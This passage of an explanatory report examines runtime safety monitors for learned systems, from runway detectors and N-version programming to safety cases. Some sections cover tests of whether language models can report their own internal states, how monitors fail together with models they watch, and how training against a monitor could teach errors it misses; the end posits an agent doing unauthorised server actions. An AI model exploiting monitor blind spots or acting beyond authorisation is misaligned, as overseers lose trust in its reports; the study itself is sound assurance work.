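| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on about a fifth of the images. The OOD monitor cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.161, with an availability cost of 0.150. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected correct answers on 31 percent of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, but that they make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

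The share of accepted answers that were wrong, shown in the last column, fell less than the residual hazard. It was 20.2 percent with no monitor and 17.7 percent with all three running. Most of the fall in residual hazard came from giving fewer answers. The OOD monitor rejected 19.1 percent of the images and achieved a safety gain of 0.041, while rejecting that many at random would have given 0.039. This also weakens the evidence that the monitors complement each other, because monitors that raised alarms at random would catch different errors too.

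These figures are a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the specification rather than catch errors. The OMS monitor was the most selective. About 38 percent of its alarms were true, nearly twice the share expected from random alarms.

The OMS monitor may have missed many errors because it checks the values behind each box that the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when the detector draws no box. The detector's precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply that it drew only about 90 boxes per 100 images. Every image contained a runway, so every image without a box was an error, and these images would make up about half of all errors. A simple extra rule that raised an alarm whenever the detector found no runway might have caught more errors than any of the three monitors.

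### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels each. They did not test the ODD monitor because it could not have detected these corruptions, which left the position data unchanged. The table shows the results at the strongest level.

| Corruption | Residual hazard with no monitor | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost |
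|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 0.324 | 0.104 |
| Random noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

The OOD monitor achieved its perfect scores of zero by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything is right for strong noise, which made the detector wrong on 82 percent of images. But with the weakest noise, the detector was still right on 68 percent of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruption is rare. At the middle level of frosted blur, the monitor caught only about one error in six.

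The activation monitor did much worse than the OOD monitor on most of the corrupted images. With brightness, fog and the two kinds of blur, it caught between 16 and 34 percent of errors, compared with 20 percent on the clean images. With strong noise, it caught only 6 percent and rejected 46 percent of the correct answers, so random alarms would have done better. The noise probably stopped the detector from drawing boxes on most of the images it got wrong, so the monitor mainly examined correct answers. Dario and colleagues recommend first using an OOD monitor to remove clearly abnormal images, because corruption also disturbs the activations that an OMS monitor reads.

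All of these images were synthetic. The dataset also contains real footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. The results therefore don't show how either the detector or its monitors would perform with a real camera.

### From single images to whole journeys

In the runway experiment, each image is counted separately, but an aircraft or a car has to act on a long series of images. Guerin and colleagues show how much this difference can change a monitor's score. They simulated a car with an automatic braking system and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked for low-contrast images and objects that appeared suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare in the images.

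The monitor did well when scored image by image, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. It did much worse when scored by what happened to the car. Without the monitor, about 15 percent of the runs would have ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions, but it also cut the time the car spent moving by 80 percent.

A false alarm rate that is low per image can still be too high when one alarm ends the journey. Each run lasted 220 frames. If frames were independent, a monitor with a 5 percent false alarm rate would have about one chance in 80,000 of completing a run without a false alarm. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about 0.3 percent. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so false alarms cluster and the odds are better than this, but testers have to run whole journeys to find out how much better.

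False alarms can also be dangerous. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor checks the candidate sites. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored on the candidate sites, but a safety gain of only 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212 when scored on where the drone would actually come down. On some images, the monitor made the landing less safe because it rejected a good site and left no other.

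Testing has to continue after the system enters service. Ferreira and colleagues note that the correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so operators have to record the sensor data and label it later. They should repeat this periodically because conditions drift from those in the original test.

### What tests of self-reports must add

When a language model reports on its own state, testers need the same counts of hits, misses and false alarms. They also have to rule out ways the model could give the right answer without access to that state.

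Experimenters measure the false-report rate in control runs, where they change nothing. Published tests often include few control runs. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false reports in 30 control runs with Qwen and 50 with Llama. By the same calculation as for missed errors, this shows only that the rate is below about 10 percent for Qwen and 6 percent for Llama.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, assembled an unusually full set of controls. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether anything in their computation had changed. The design compares the answers with three kinds of control:

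- Sham runs alter nothing, so a model that always answers yes gets no credit.
- Random disturbances do about as much damage to the output as the real alteration, to test whether the model detects more than general disruption.
- A second copy of the model sees only the visible text, to test whether an outsider could have given the same answer.

None of the models did better than chance. In 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. An insensitive test could also produce this result, so Ferrara trained one model to report the alterations. It classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, which shows that the test can detect the ability when a model has it. Probes on the activations of two models without this training detected the alterations with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy, so the activations contained information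 that the models did not report.

Ferrara calculates that any real effect on AUROC is smaller than 0.15 percentage points. That bound is tight partly because one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time. Its stated confidence did vary, and separated real from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so testers should score a model's confidence as well as its answer. Ferrara also carried out the planned controls only in part, matching the damage from random disturbances properly for only one model and using only the weakest of three planned outside observers. The models had at most 15 billion weights, so the result does not rule out the ability in larger ones.

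Tests of whether a model can predict its own behaviour also need a comparison with outsiders. Singh and colleagues used classifiers that saw only the input. *Strangers to Themselves* adds a simpler control by asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general". When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about AI agents in general matched their own behaviour slightly better (a correlation of 0.28) than their predictions about themselves did (0.24). The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* matched it better still (0.35). Without these controls, the correlation of 0.24 might have been mistaken for slight self-knowledge. Asking models about themselves did have one clear effect, which was to lower their estimates of harmful behaviour compared with asking about AI agents in general.

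A result applies only to the version and the conditions tested. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence they had altered. Early in its training, OLMo 3 32B was right 11.1 percent of the time, which is chance. The released base version was right 89.6 percent of the time when the disturbance was at layer 0, but only 37.7 percent when it was at layer 6.

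Even the high score may not reflect much self-knowledge. A probe identified the disturbed sentence 37.2 percent of the time in an untrained network, so the disturbance leaves an easily detected trace. A model could learn to report that trace without being able to report anything else about its computation.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, training a model on records of its own behaviour sometimes helped it predict that behaviour, but the training also changed how it behaved, so its new self-reports partly described the model as it was before training. Developers therefore need to retest a self-monitor after every update, including updates meant to improve its self-reports.

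## What if the monitor fails together with the system it watches?

A monitor helps only if it raises an alarm when the system is wrong. The chance that an error gets past it is

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(no alarm | error)

where the bar means "given". Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 1 percent of approaches. If its monitor misses 10 percent of these errors, 0.1 percent of approaches have an undetected error. If the inputs that confuse the detector also confuse the monitor, so that it misses 60 percent, the figure is 0.6 percent.

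Testing the detector and the monitor separately and multiplying their failure rates works only if their failures are independent, meaning that an error by the detector does not make a failure of the monitor any more likely. A common-cause failure, in which two components fail from one shared cause, breaks this assumption.

Testers can measure how often the monitor misses the system's own errors instead of assuming that the two fail independently. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a perception network broke a safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and a monitor caught 29 of these failures. But 31 failures are too few to rule out a miss rate of almost one in five.

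### What a self-monitor shares with its model

A self-monitor usually uses the same sensors as the model it watches, so a smeared lens affects the input to both. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) points out that one sensor failure can cause several networks to give the same wrong answer, and found no published method for identifying such failures and defending against them. A separate sensor helps. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that check a camera-based network against laser distance measurements, or compare its results on images from two cameras.

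The model and its monitor often share training data too. If someone labels a disused runway as active, the detector learns the mistake, and an activation monitor stores the resulting activations as normal.

An activation monitor also depends on the features the network has learned. If the network's layers discard whatever distinguishes a taxiway from a runway, both produce the same activations and the monitor cannot tell them apart. In the runway tests, both the detector and its activation monitor failed under heavy image noise. When a language model outputs a confidence estimate for its own answer, the same weights produce both, so one bad update can damage both.

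*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found this weakness in language models. Models repeat some wrong answers every time they are asked the same question, and detectors that used only the answering model's own features did poorly on these errors. The errors were mostly specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The paper therefore proposes having a second model read the first model's answer and placing a probe on the second model.

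A monitor that takes its own measurements can still fail together with the system it watches if its alarm depends on a judgement about that system's health. On a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the cause. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that seemed healthier sent the commands to the pumps, but it had a fault that stopped its commands from getting through. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the warning system discarded its warnings unless both computers had failed.

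### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers have long had separate teams build the same thing in the hope that the versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to one specification, and the system takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

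Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs also fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

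Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Their figures for pairs of programs show what this could mean for a monitor. Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20, written at the other university, failed on every one of them. Program 20 failed on less than 0.1 percent of all tests, so its overall record gave no hint that it would be useless as a backup for program 8. (A system that compared the two outputs might still have raised an alarm, if the wrong answers differed.)

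About half of the faults involved two or more programs. More than one student, for instance, forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it fails.

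*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports that later studies sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated the correlation between programs' failures. On average, adding a second, different program makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely. That is a large benefit, but if each program failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, adding the second would make failure 10,000 times less likely.

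Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with them. If one model writes all the versions, they all depend on the same training, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was for the versions written by 27 students.

### Hard inputs

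Components can fail together even if they share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* defines the difficulty of an input as the chance that a system will fail on it. Suppose two detectors each fail on 1 percent of images. If every image were equally difficult, both would fail on 0.01 percent. Suppose instead all the failures occur in the 2 percent of images that show fog, where each detector fails half the time. Both then fail on a quarter of the foggy images, or 0.5 percent of all images, which is 50 times as many.

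Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula:

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the two failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B measure how hard an input is for each component. The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both, but engineers rarely know its value. In the fog example it is 0.0049, far more than the product of the failure rates, 0.0001.

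Testing the two components together could show how often both fail at once, but rare failures are hard to measure by testing. If each component fails once in 10,000 inputs and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same input only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testers cannot feasibly validate independence at such levels, but think they can establish modest confidence in it or find signs that it is absent.

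### When the model improves and the monitor gets worse

A monitor's miss rate also depends on which errors the system makes, so it can change even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network. The monitor was a conventional program with its own laser sensor, and it braked when the car came too close to an obstacle. They compared two stages of the network's training, with the monitor unchanged. The table shows their results, averaged over four levels of traffic.

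| | Earlier driver | Driver after more training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 74.5% | 57.8% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

More training made the driver safer on its own but made the driver and monitor together less safe. The driver had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and more of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who assumed that the monitor caught the same share of crashes as before the extra training would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, 39 percent below the true figure.

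The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. But it shows that a safety argument cannot assume a monitor's catch rate will stay the same from one version of a model to the next. Training a model against its own monitor could teach the model to make errors that the monitor does not detect.

Retraining can also introduce new errors. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that looks for attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had previously got right. If a detector had been right in exactly those cases where a separate laser-based check was wrong, retraining could make both fail on the same inputs. The researchers had not studied whether this happens, but found no evidence to rule it out.

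### A second channel that may be perfect

In one arrangement, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, and it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. The other system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might believe it has no design faults.

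They call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so assessors estimate the probability *p*_B that channel B is imperfect. The argument then has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time channel A does. The system then fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect.
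3. The difficulty of the input affects whether A fails, but B either contains a fault or does not, whatever the input. Fog can make A more likely to fail, but it cannot put a fault into B's design.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Assessors still have to allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding one in 100,000 to the failure probability for these, a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for common-cause failures. That doubles the total to about two in 100,000, and improving either channel further will not bring it below one in 100,000. When a monitor watches a working system, they also add a term for shared parts such as sensors. This term could be large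 if both use the same camera.

The result suits a simple conventional guard. For a runway detector, the guard might use GPS to compare the position the detector marks with the runway's surveyed coordinates, and command the aircraft to climb away if they don't match. Such a program could be short enough for engineers to specify it exactly and prove that the code meets the specification.

The result does not help with a learned monitor, because testers already know that it misses errors. SelfChecker, for example, missed about 40 percent of wrong answers on average. A single failure in testing disproves perfection, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound becomes *p*_A, as if there were no monitor. The monitor may still catch many errors, but engineers have to show this by measuring its miss rate on the system's own errors. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical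 Systems* (2023) also describes it as unlikely that a neural network could be possibly perfect, given how many adversarial attacks exist. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict the simple product to "special cases" in which the second channel is simple enough (*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*).

A monitor that works perfectly can still cause harm if it checks the wrong property. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor worked exactly as its designers specified.

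### How confidence in a design supports a prediction

Engineers who are confident that a guard has no faults can also predict more from its test record. Using conservative Bayesian inference, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, with 95 percent confidence in a design, *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more.

If a guard has run for 10,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the formula from Littlewood and Strigini puts its chance of running another 100,000 hours without a failure at 9 percent.

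Now suppose that reviewers had a confidence of θ = 0.95 before the test that the guard contained no faults. If they were right, it will never fail. If they were wrong, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ*t*₀)]

The method is conservative because the analyst chooses the failure rate λ that gives the lowest chance of no failure. Here that rate is about one failure in 40,000 hours. A guard with this rate would probably have passed the test but would probably fail in the next 100,000 hours. Even with this worst-case rate, the method gives a 96 percent chance of no failure.

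Most of this figure comes from the reviewers' confidence rather than from the test. The same reasoning would have given 95 percent before the guard had run at all. If the reviewers were only 50 percent confident, the figure after the test would be about 60 percent. The method guarantees nothing if they have no confidence at all, as is the case for a learned monitor that has already missed errors.

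### From an unguarded system to layered guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to combine learned components with guards. In each, a perception system builds a picture of the surroundings, and an action system uses it to decide what to do. The table applies their comparison to a self-driving car. "Assured" means engineers can justify a strong safety claim for the whole system.

| Arrangement | Assured? | Reason |
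|---|---|---|
| 1. Learned perception and actions, no guard | No | Everything depends on the learned parts |
| 2. Adds a conventional backup guard with its own sensing, such as emergency braking | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards | The guard does not need the learned parts, but its interventions are crude |
| 3. Instead adds a guard that checks actions against the car's own picture | No | A pedestrian missing from the picture is missing for the guard too |
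| 4. Combines 2 and 3 | Yes | The action guard reduces how often the backup has to act |
| 5. Like 3, but a different perception system supplies the guard's picture | No | Nobody has shown that either picture is accurate |
| 6. Like 3, but different perception systems contribute to one picture | Weakly | The picture is probably better, but the evidence for this is limited |
| 7. Combines 2 and 6 | Yes | There is some evidence that the backup will seldom have to act |
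| 8. Like 7, but with several backup guards for different conditions | Yes | Each guard can be better suited to its task |

In the last arrangement, one guard might use radar and emergency braking in heavy traffic, while another scans further ahead on a motorway and reduces speed. Engineers also have to assure the component that chooses between the guards.

Every assured arrangement in the table has a conventional backup that does not depend on the learned components. A self-monitor that reads activations cannot replace that backup. It is most similar to the guard in the third arrangement, because its output depends on the network it checks.

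*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes a design in which a verified safety layer can use information from learned components. Its proof requires this information to come from functions independent of the one being guarded, and assumes that the safety layer never produces faults within its verified domain. Engineers would violate the independence condition if they fed the output of a detector's self-monitor into the guard for that detector.

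A weakly assured self-monitor can still be useful if it reduces how often a strongly assured backup has to act. Nuclear plants use layers like this. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system steers the plant back when it approaches unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. The limitation system does not have to meet the plant's safety target to be useful, because it almost certainly prevents some shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

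Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example for cars. The main system might identify an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. An emergency backup would brake hard at the last moment, but a middle layer that detected an obstacle without identifying it could change lanes earlier.

The same applies to the runway detector that is wrong on 1 percent of approaches, or 10 in every 1,000. A self-monitor that misses 60 percent of these errors still catches four, and can alert the pilots early enough for a calm correction. The GPS guard then has six errors to catch instead of ten. As long as the self-monitor's own interventions are safe, it cannot increase the number of errors that get past both.

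Engineers should still test the layers together. The six errors that reach the guard may be harder to detect than the four that the self-monitor caught, so the guard may catch a smaller share of them than it would of all ten. False alarms are also a problem, because pilots who often have to correct a good approach may start to ignore the self-monitor.

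## How does a self-monitor enter a safety case?

The value of a self-monitor in a safety case depends on the claim it supports and the evidence for that claim. For a runway detector, the natural claim is that the aircraft rarely acts on a wrong position without a timely warning. Four smaller claims support it: the monitor catches the errors that matter, the response comes in time, false alarms are tolerable, and the evidence stays valid after changes.

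### A monitor and a top claim

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) describes a monitor that suits such an argument. A network marks the runway's four corners in the image and attaches a standard deviation σ to each coordinate. A conventional program, given the real corners' locations, finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the marks. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there. If the marks are far from the calculated corners, no aircraft position could have produced them. GPS receivers use a similar check to find faulty satellite signals.

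In essence, the program adds up the eight gaps *r* between marked and calculated coordinates, each measured in standard deviations:

*S* = (*r*₁/σ₁)² + (*r*₂/σ₂)² + … + (*r*₈/σ₈)²

The aircraft's position and attitude account for six of the eight numbers, which leaves two. If the network's errors follow the bell curves it predicts, *S* exceeds a threshold *t* by chance with probability e^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives false alarms on 1 percent of images.

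Suppose the top claim is that the detector gives a dangerously wrong position, and no response comes in time, on at most one approach in 10,000. The real figure would come from the aircraft's hazard analysis. The figure here is much looser than the limit for a catastrophe because it assumes that the pilots can see the runway and that a separate guard backs up the detector.

Let *e* be the share of approaches with a dangerous error, *m* the share of those errors that the monitor misses, and *l* the share of caught errors for which the response is late. Then

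P(error without a timely response) = *e* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*l*]

If *e* is 1 percent, the part in brackets can be at most 1 percent, so the engineers might allow 0.5 percent each for misses and late responses. False alarms do not appear in the formula, but they can raise *l*, because pilots who distrust an alarm react to it slowly. The claim about changes lets engineers apply last year's measurements to next year's flights.

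### Catching the errors that matter

The evidence starts with a list of dangerous errors from the hazard analysis, followed by a test on real examples of each. In one case Valentin and colleagues describe, the network put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When they introduced the same error into their validation images, the values of *S* were clearly separate from the normal ones, which is good evidence about that one kind of error.

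Showing with 95 percent confidence that *m* is below 0.5 percent would require the monitor to catch about 600 errors without a miss. At one error per 100 approaches, that takes about 60,000 approaches. Testing the detector, monitor and pilots together would need only 30,000 approaches without a failure, but pilots would have to fly all of them. If the safety case makes separate claims about the monitor and the pilots, engineers can test the monitor on recorded images and the pilots in a simulator.

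This claim could fail because the check detects only disagreement among the corners. If the detector marks a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners shift together, and some aircraft position fits them perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated. The safety case therefore needs another way to cover this hazard, such as a guard that compares the result with GPS.

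### Responding in time

At 140 knots on a normal three-degree glide path, an aircraft descends about 3.8 metres a second. If the detector's position estimate goes wrong at a height of 60 metres and the aircraft must stop descending by 30 metres, there are about eight seconds to detect the error and stop the descent.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Process an image and run the check | 0.03 s |
| Wait to see whether the alarm persists | 0.50 s |
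| Pilot notices the alarm and starts a climb | 3.00 s |
| Aircraft stops descending | 3.50 s |
| Margin | 0.97 s |

Only the first figure is based on measurements, in which the networks built by Valentin and colleagues ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The others are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to measure them in simulators and flight tests. Measuring the average reaction time is not enough, because *l* stays below 0.5 percent only if fewer than one pilot in 200 takes longer than about four seconds.

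The argument fails if an error begins below about 57 metres, because that leaves less than the seven seconds the budgeted steps require. The designers would have to stop using the detector at that height or make the climb automatic.

A prompt response may still be unsafe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A climb away from the runway could bring an aircraft into conflict with other traffic, so the safety case needs evidence about the climb as well as the alarm.

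### Keeping false alarms tolerable

An approach from three nautical miles lasts about 77 seconds, or 2,300 images at 30 a second. If 1 percent of images caused false alarms, the pilots would get about 23 per approach. Reducing this to one false alarm in 1,000 approaches would require raising the threshold from 9.2 to about 29, assuming the images were independent. The higher threshold depends on the extreme end of the bell curve, and the 1,261 validation images are far too few to check it.

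The monitor can instead wait for an alarm to persist, as in the time budget. This removes brief false alarms but not the long runs of them that haze might cause. Each extra half-second of waiting also uses up half the margin. Engineers should therefore count false alarms per approach, on recorded flights in all the weather the specification allows.

The check also depends on the network's predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's uncertainties were slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. On safety grounds, they prefer a network that slightly overestimates its uncertainty. If the true errors are 20 percent larger than the network predicts, a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1 percent of images gives them on 4 percent. But increasing the predicted uncertainties also makes *S* smaller, so the check misses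 more errors.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the cost and risk of a needless climb. Dario and colleagues did not quantify that cost in their tests of three runway monitors.

### Keeping the evidence valid

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that nobody can presume evidence is still valid after a material change, such as a change in software, calibration or human behaviour. The safety case therefore needs a record of which versions the engineers tested and a procedure for deciding what to retest after each change. For example, if they retrain the detector, they have to measure *m* again even if the monitor has not changed.

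The procedure can fail when nobody recognises a change as relevant. For example, an airport might move the start of a runway while the aircraft's database keeps the old coordinates. The detector would mark the new corners correctly, but the monitor would compare them with the old ones. The test results would no longer apply, even though the software had not changed.

### Three roles for a monitor

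A monitor that triggers a safe response needs evidence for all four claims. If the same program is used for a less demanding task, the evidence can be weaker.

A self-monitor could track whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold indicates that a claim in the safety case may be false. Suppose a fleet makes 2,000 approaches a month, with errors on 1 percent of them and one false alarm per 1,000 approaches. The operator then expects about 22 alarms. Chance alone would rarely push the monthly count above 36, so that could be the threshold. If a faulty batch of cameras doubles the error rate, the expected count rises to about 42.

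For this purpose, the monitor's miss rate needs to stay stable, while speed and any single missed error hardly matter. If the detector starts making errors that the monitor cannot detect, the count stays at 22 even though the danger has grown. Operators can guard against this by checking a sample of the detector's positions against the recorded GPS track after landing, including approaches without an alarm.

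In their University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) consider this role essential when a system's surroundings change during its life. They want the system to keep checking that it meets its safety requirements in operation and to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. Developers also need an update strategy that sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause.

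The fix depends on the kind of gap the alert exposed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, so no one has claimed that the detector can read it. The model may not have learned a rare European sign because the training set had too few examples, and more data could help. It may also have failed to learn a sign because of the training settings, in which case more pictures might not help. An SPI that counts all three as one would show that something is wrong but not which fix is needed.

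A monitor can also be used only to help investigators, in which case the safety case cannot count it as preventing accidents. Its records have to be complete, accurately timed and hard to alter, and recording them must not slow the detector down. The monitor does not have to be very accurate. A probe that ranks a wrong answer above a right one only 70 percent of the time would be a poor alarm, but it could help an investigator decide which of 1,000 recordings to examine first. The risk is that operators gradually start to treat such a signal as an alarm, although nobody has tested it as one.

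### What standards and guidance ask for

EASA's guidance covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the guidance identifies three things to monitor in operation: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The corner check covers the output. The paper proposes interpretability methods to monitor what happens between input and output, which is also the role of activation monitors.

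AMLAS, a method the University of York published in 2021 for building safety cases for machine-learning components, covers monitoring in its final stage, deployment. In this stage, developers design the surrounding system to tolerate the model's expected errors, and check during operation that their assumptions about the system and its environment still hold.

SPIs feature most prominently in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. The standard ties them to particular claims in the safety case, so a crossed threshold is a reason to re-examine the argument as well as to repair the part. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also extends safety work into operation, through field monitoring and reassessment of the assurance argument.

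ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, describes architectures in which a supervising function keeps an AI component within safe limits or switches to a backup. This function is closest to the first role. As a technical report, the document offers options and does not set requirements.

None of these documents gives a general figure for how many errors a monitor may miss. Developers have to derive a figure from their own hazard analysis, as in the runway example, and then persuade an assessor that it is right.

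### Updating failure estimates in operation

Field data can improve the estimates in a safety case, but a single failure rate may hide the conditions in which a system is weak. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate estimate for each situation. It divides the operational design domain by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, so three conditions with two values each give eight situations.

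For each situation, CUBICS records how much evidence exists as well as what it indicates. With *f* failures in *n* observations, and no prior reason to favour success or failure, the estimates are

failure rate = (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*n* + 2)

Suppose a runway detector has failed on 50 of 10,000 clear approaches and 2 of 20 hazy ones. Its estimated failure rate is 0.5 percent in clear air, with almost no uncertainty, and 13.6 percent in haze, with an uncertainty of 9 percent. If haze occurs on 5 percent of future approaches, the overall estimate is

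0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 13.6% ≈ 1.2%

Pooling all the approaches would give only 0.5 percent, because hazy approaches are much rarer in the data than they will be in service. The pooled figure appears to confirm the 1 percent error rate assumed in the runway argument, even though the weighted figure contradicts it.

The system may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates a 70 percent chance of haze when a failure occurs, CUBICS adds 0.7 of a failure to the record for haze and 0.3 to the record for clear air. This uses all the data, but a poor haze sensor would make the two records more alike than they should be.

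Herd and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a detector of people, cars and other objects in street scenes. They report that it exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate concealed. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. Narrower situations make this assumption more plausible but leave less data in each. Six conditions with three values each would produce 729 situations, so 10,000 approaches would average only about 14 per situation.

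Someone also has to check whether each output was right, because the monitor's alarms alone would leave out the errors it missed. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting results while the component runs in shadow mode, where its outputs do not affect the system, or within limits that make its errors harmless. They have so far applied CUBICS only to single components and leave combining the estimates for several components to future work.

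### An argument based on a language model's self-reports

Suppose a company lets a language-model agent maintain its servers, and asks it after each task whether it did anything without authorisation. The company offers these self-reports as evidence that unauthorised actions rarely do harm before someone notices them. The same four claims have to hold, but most of them lack support here.

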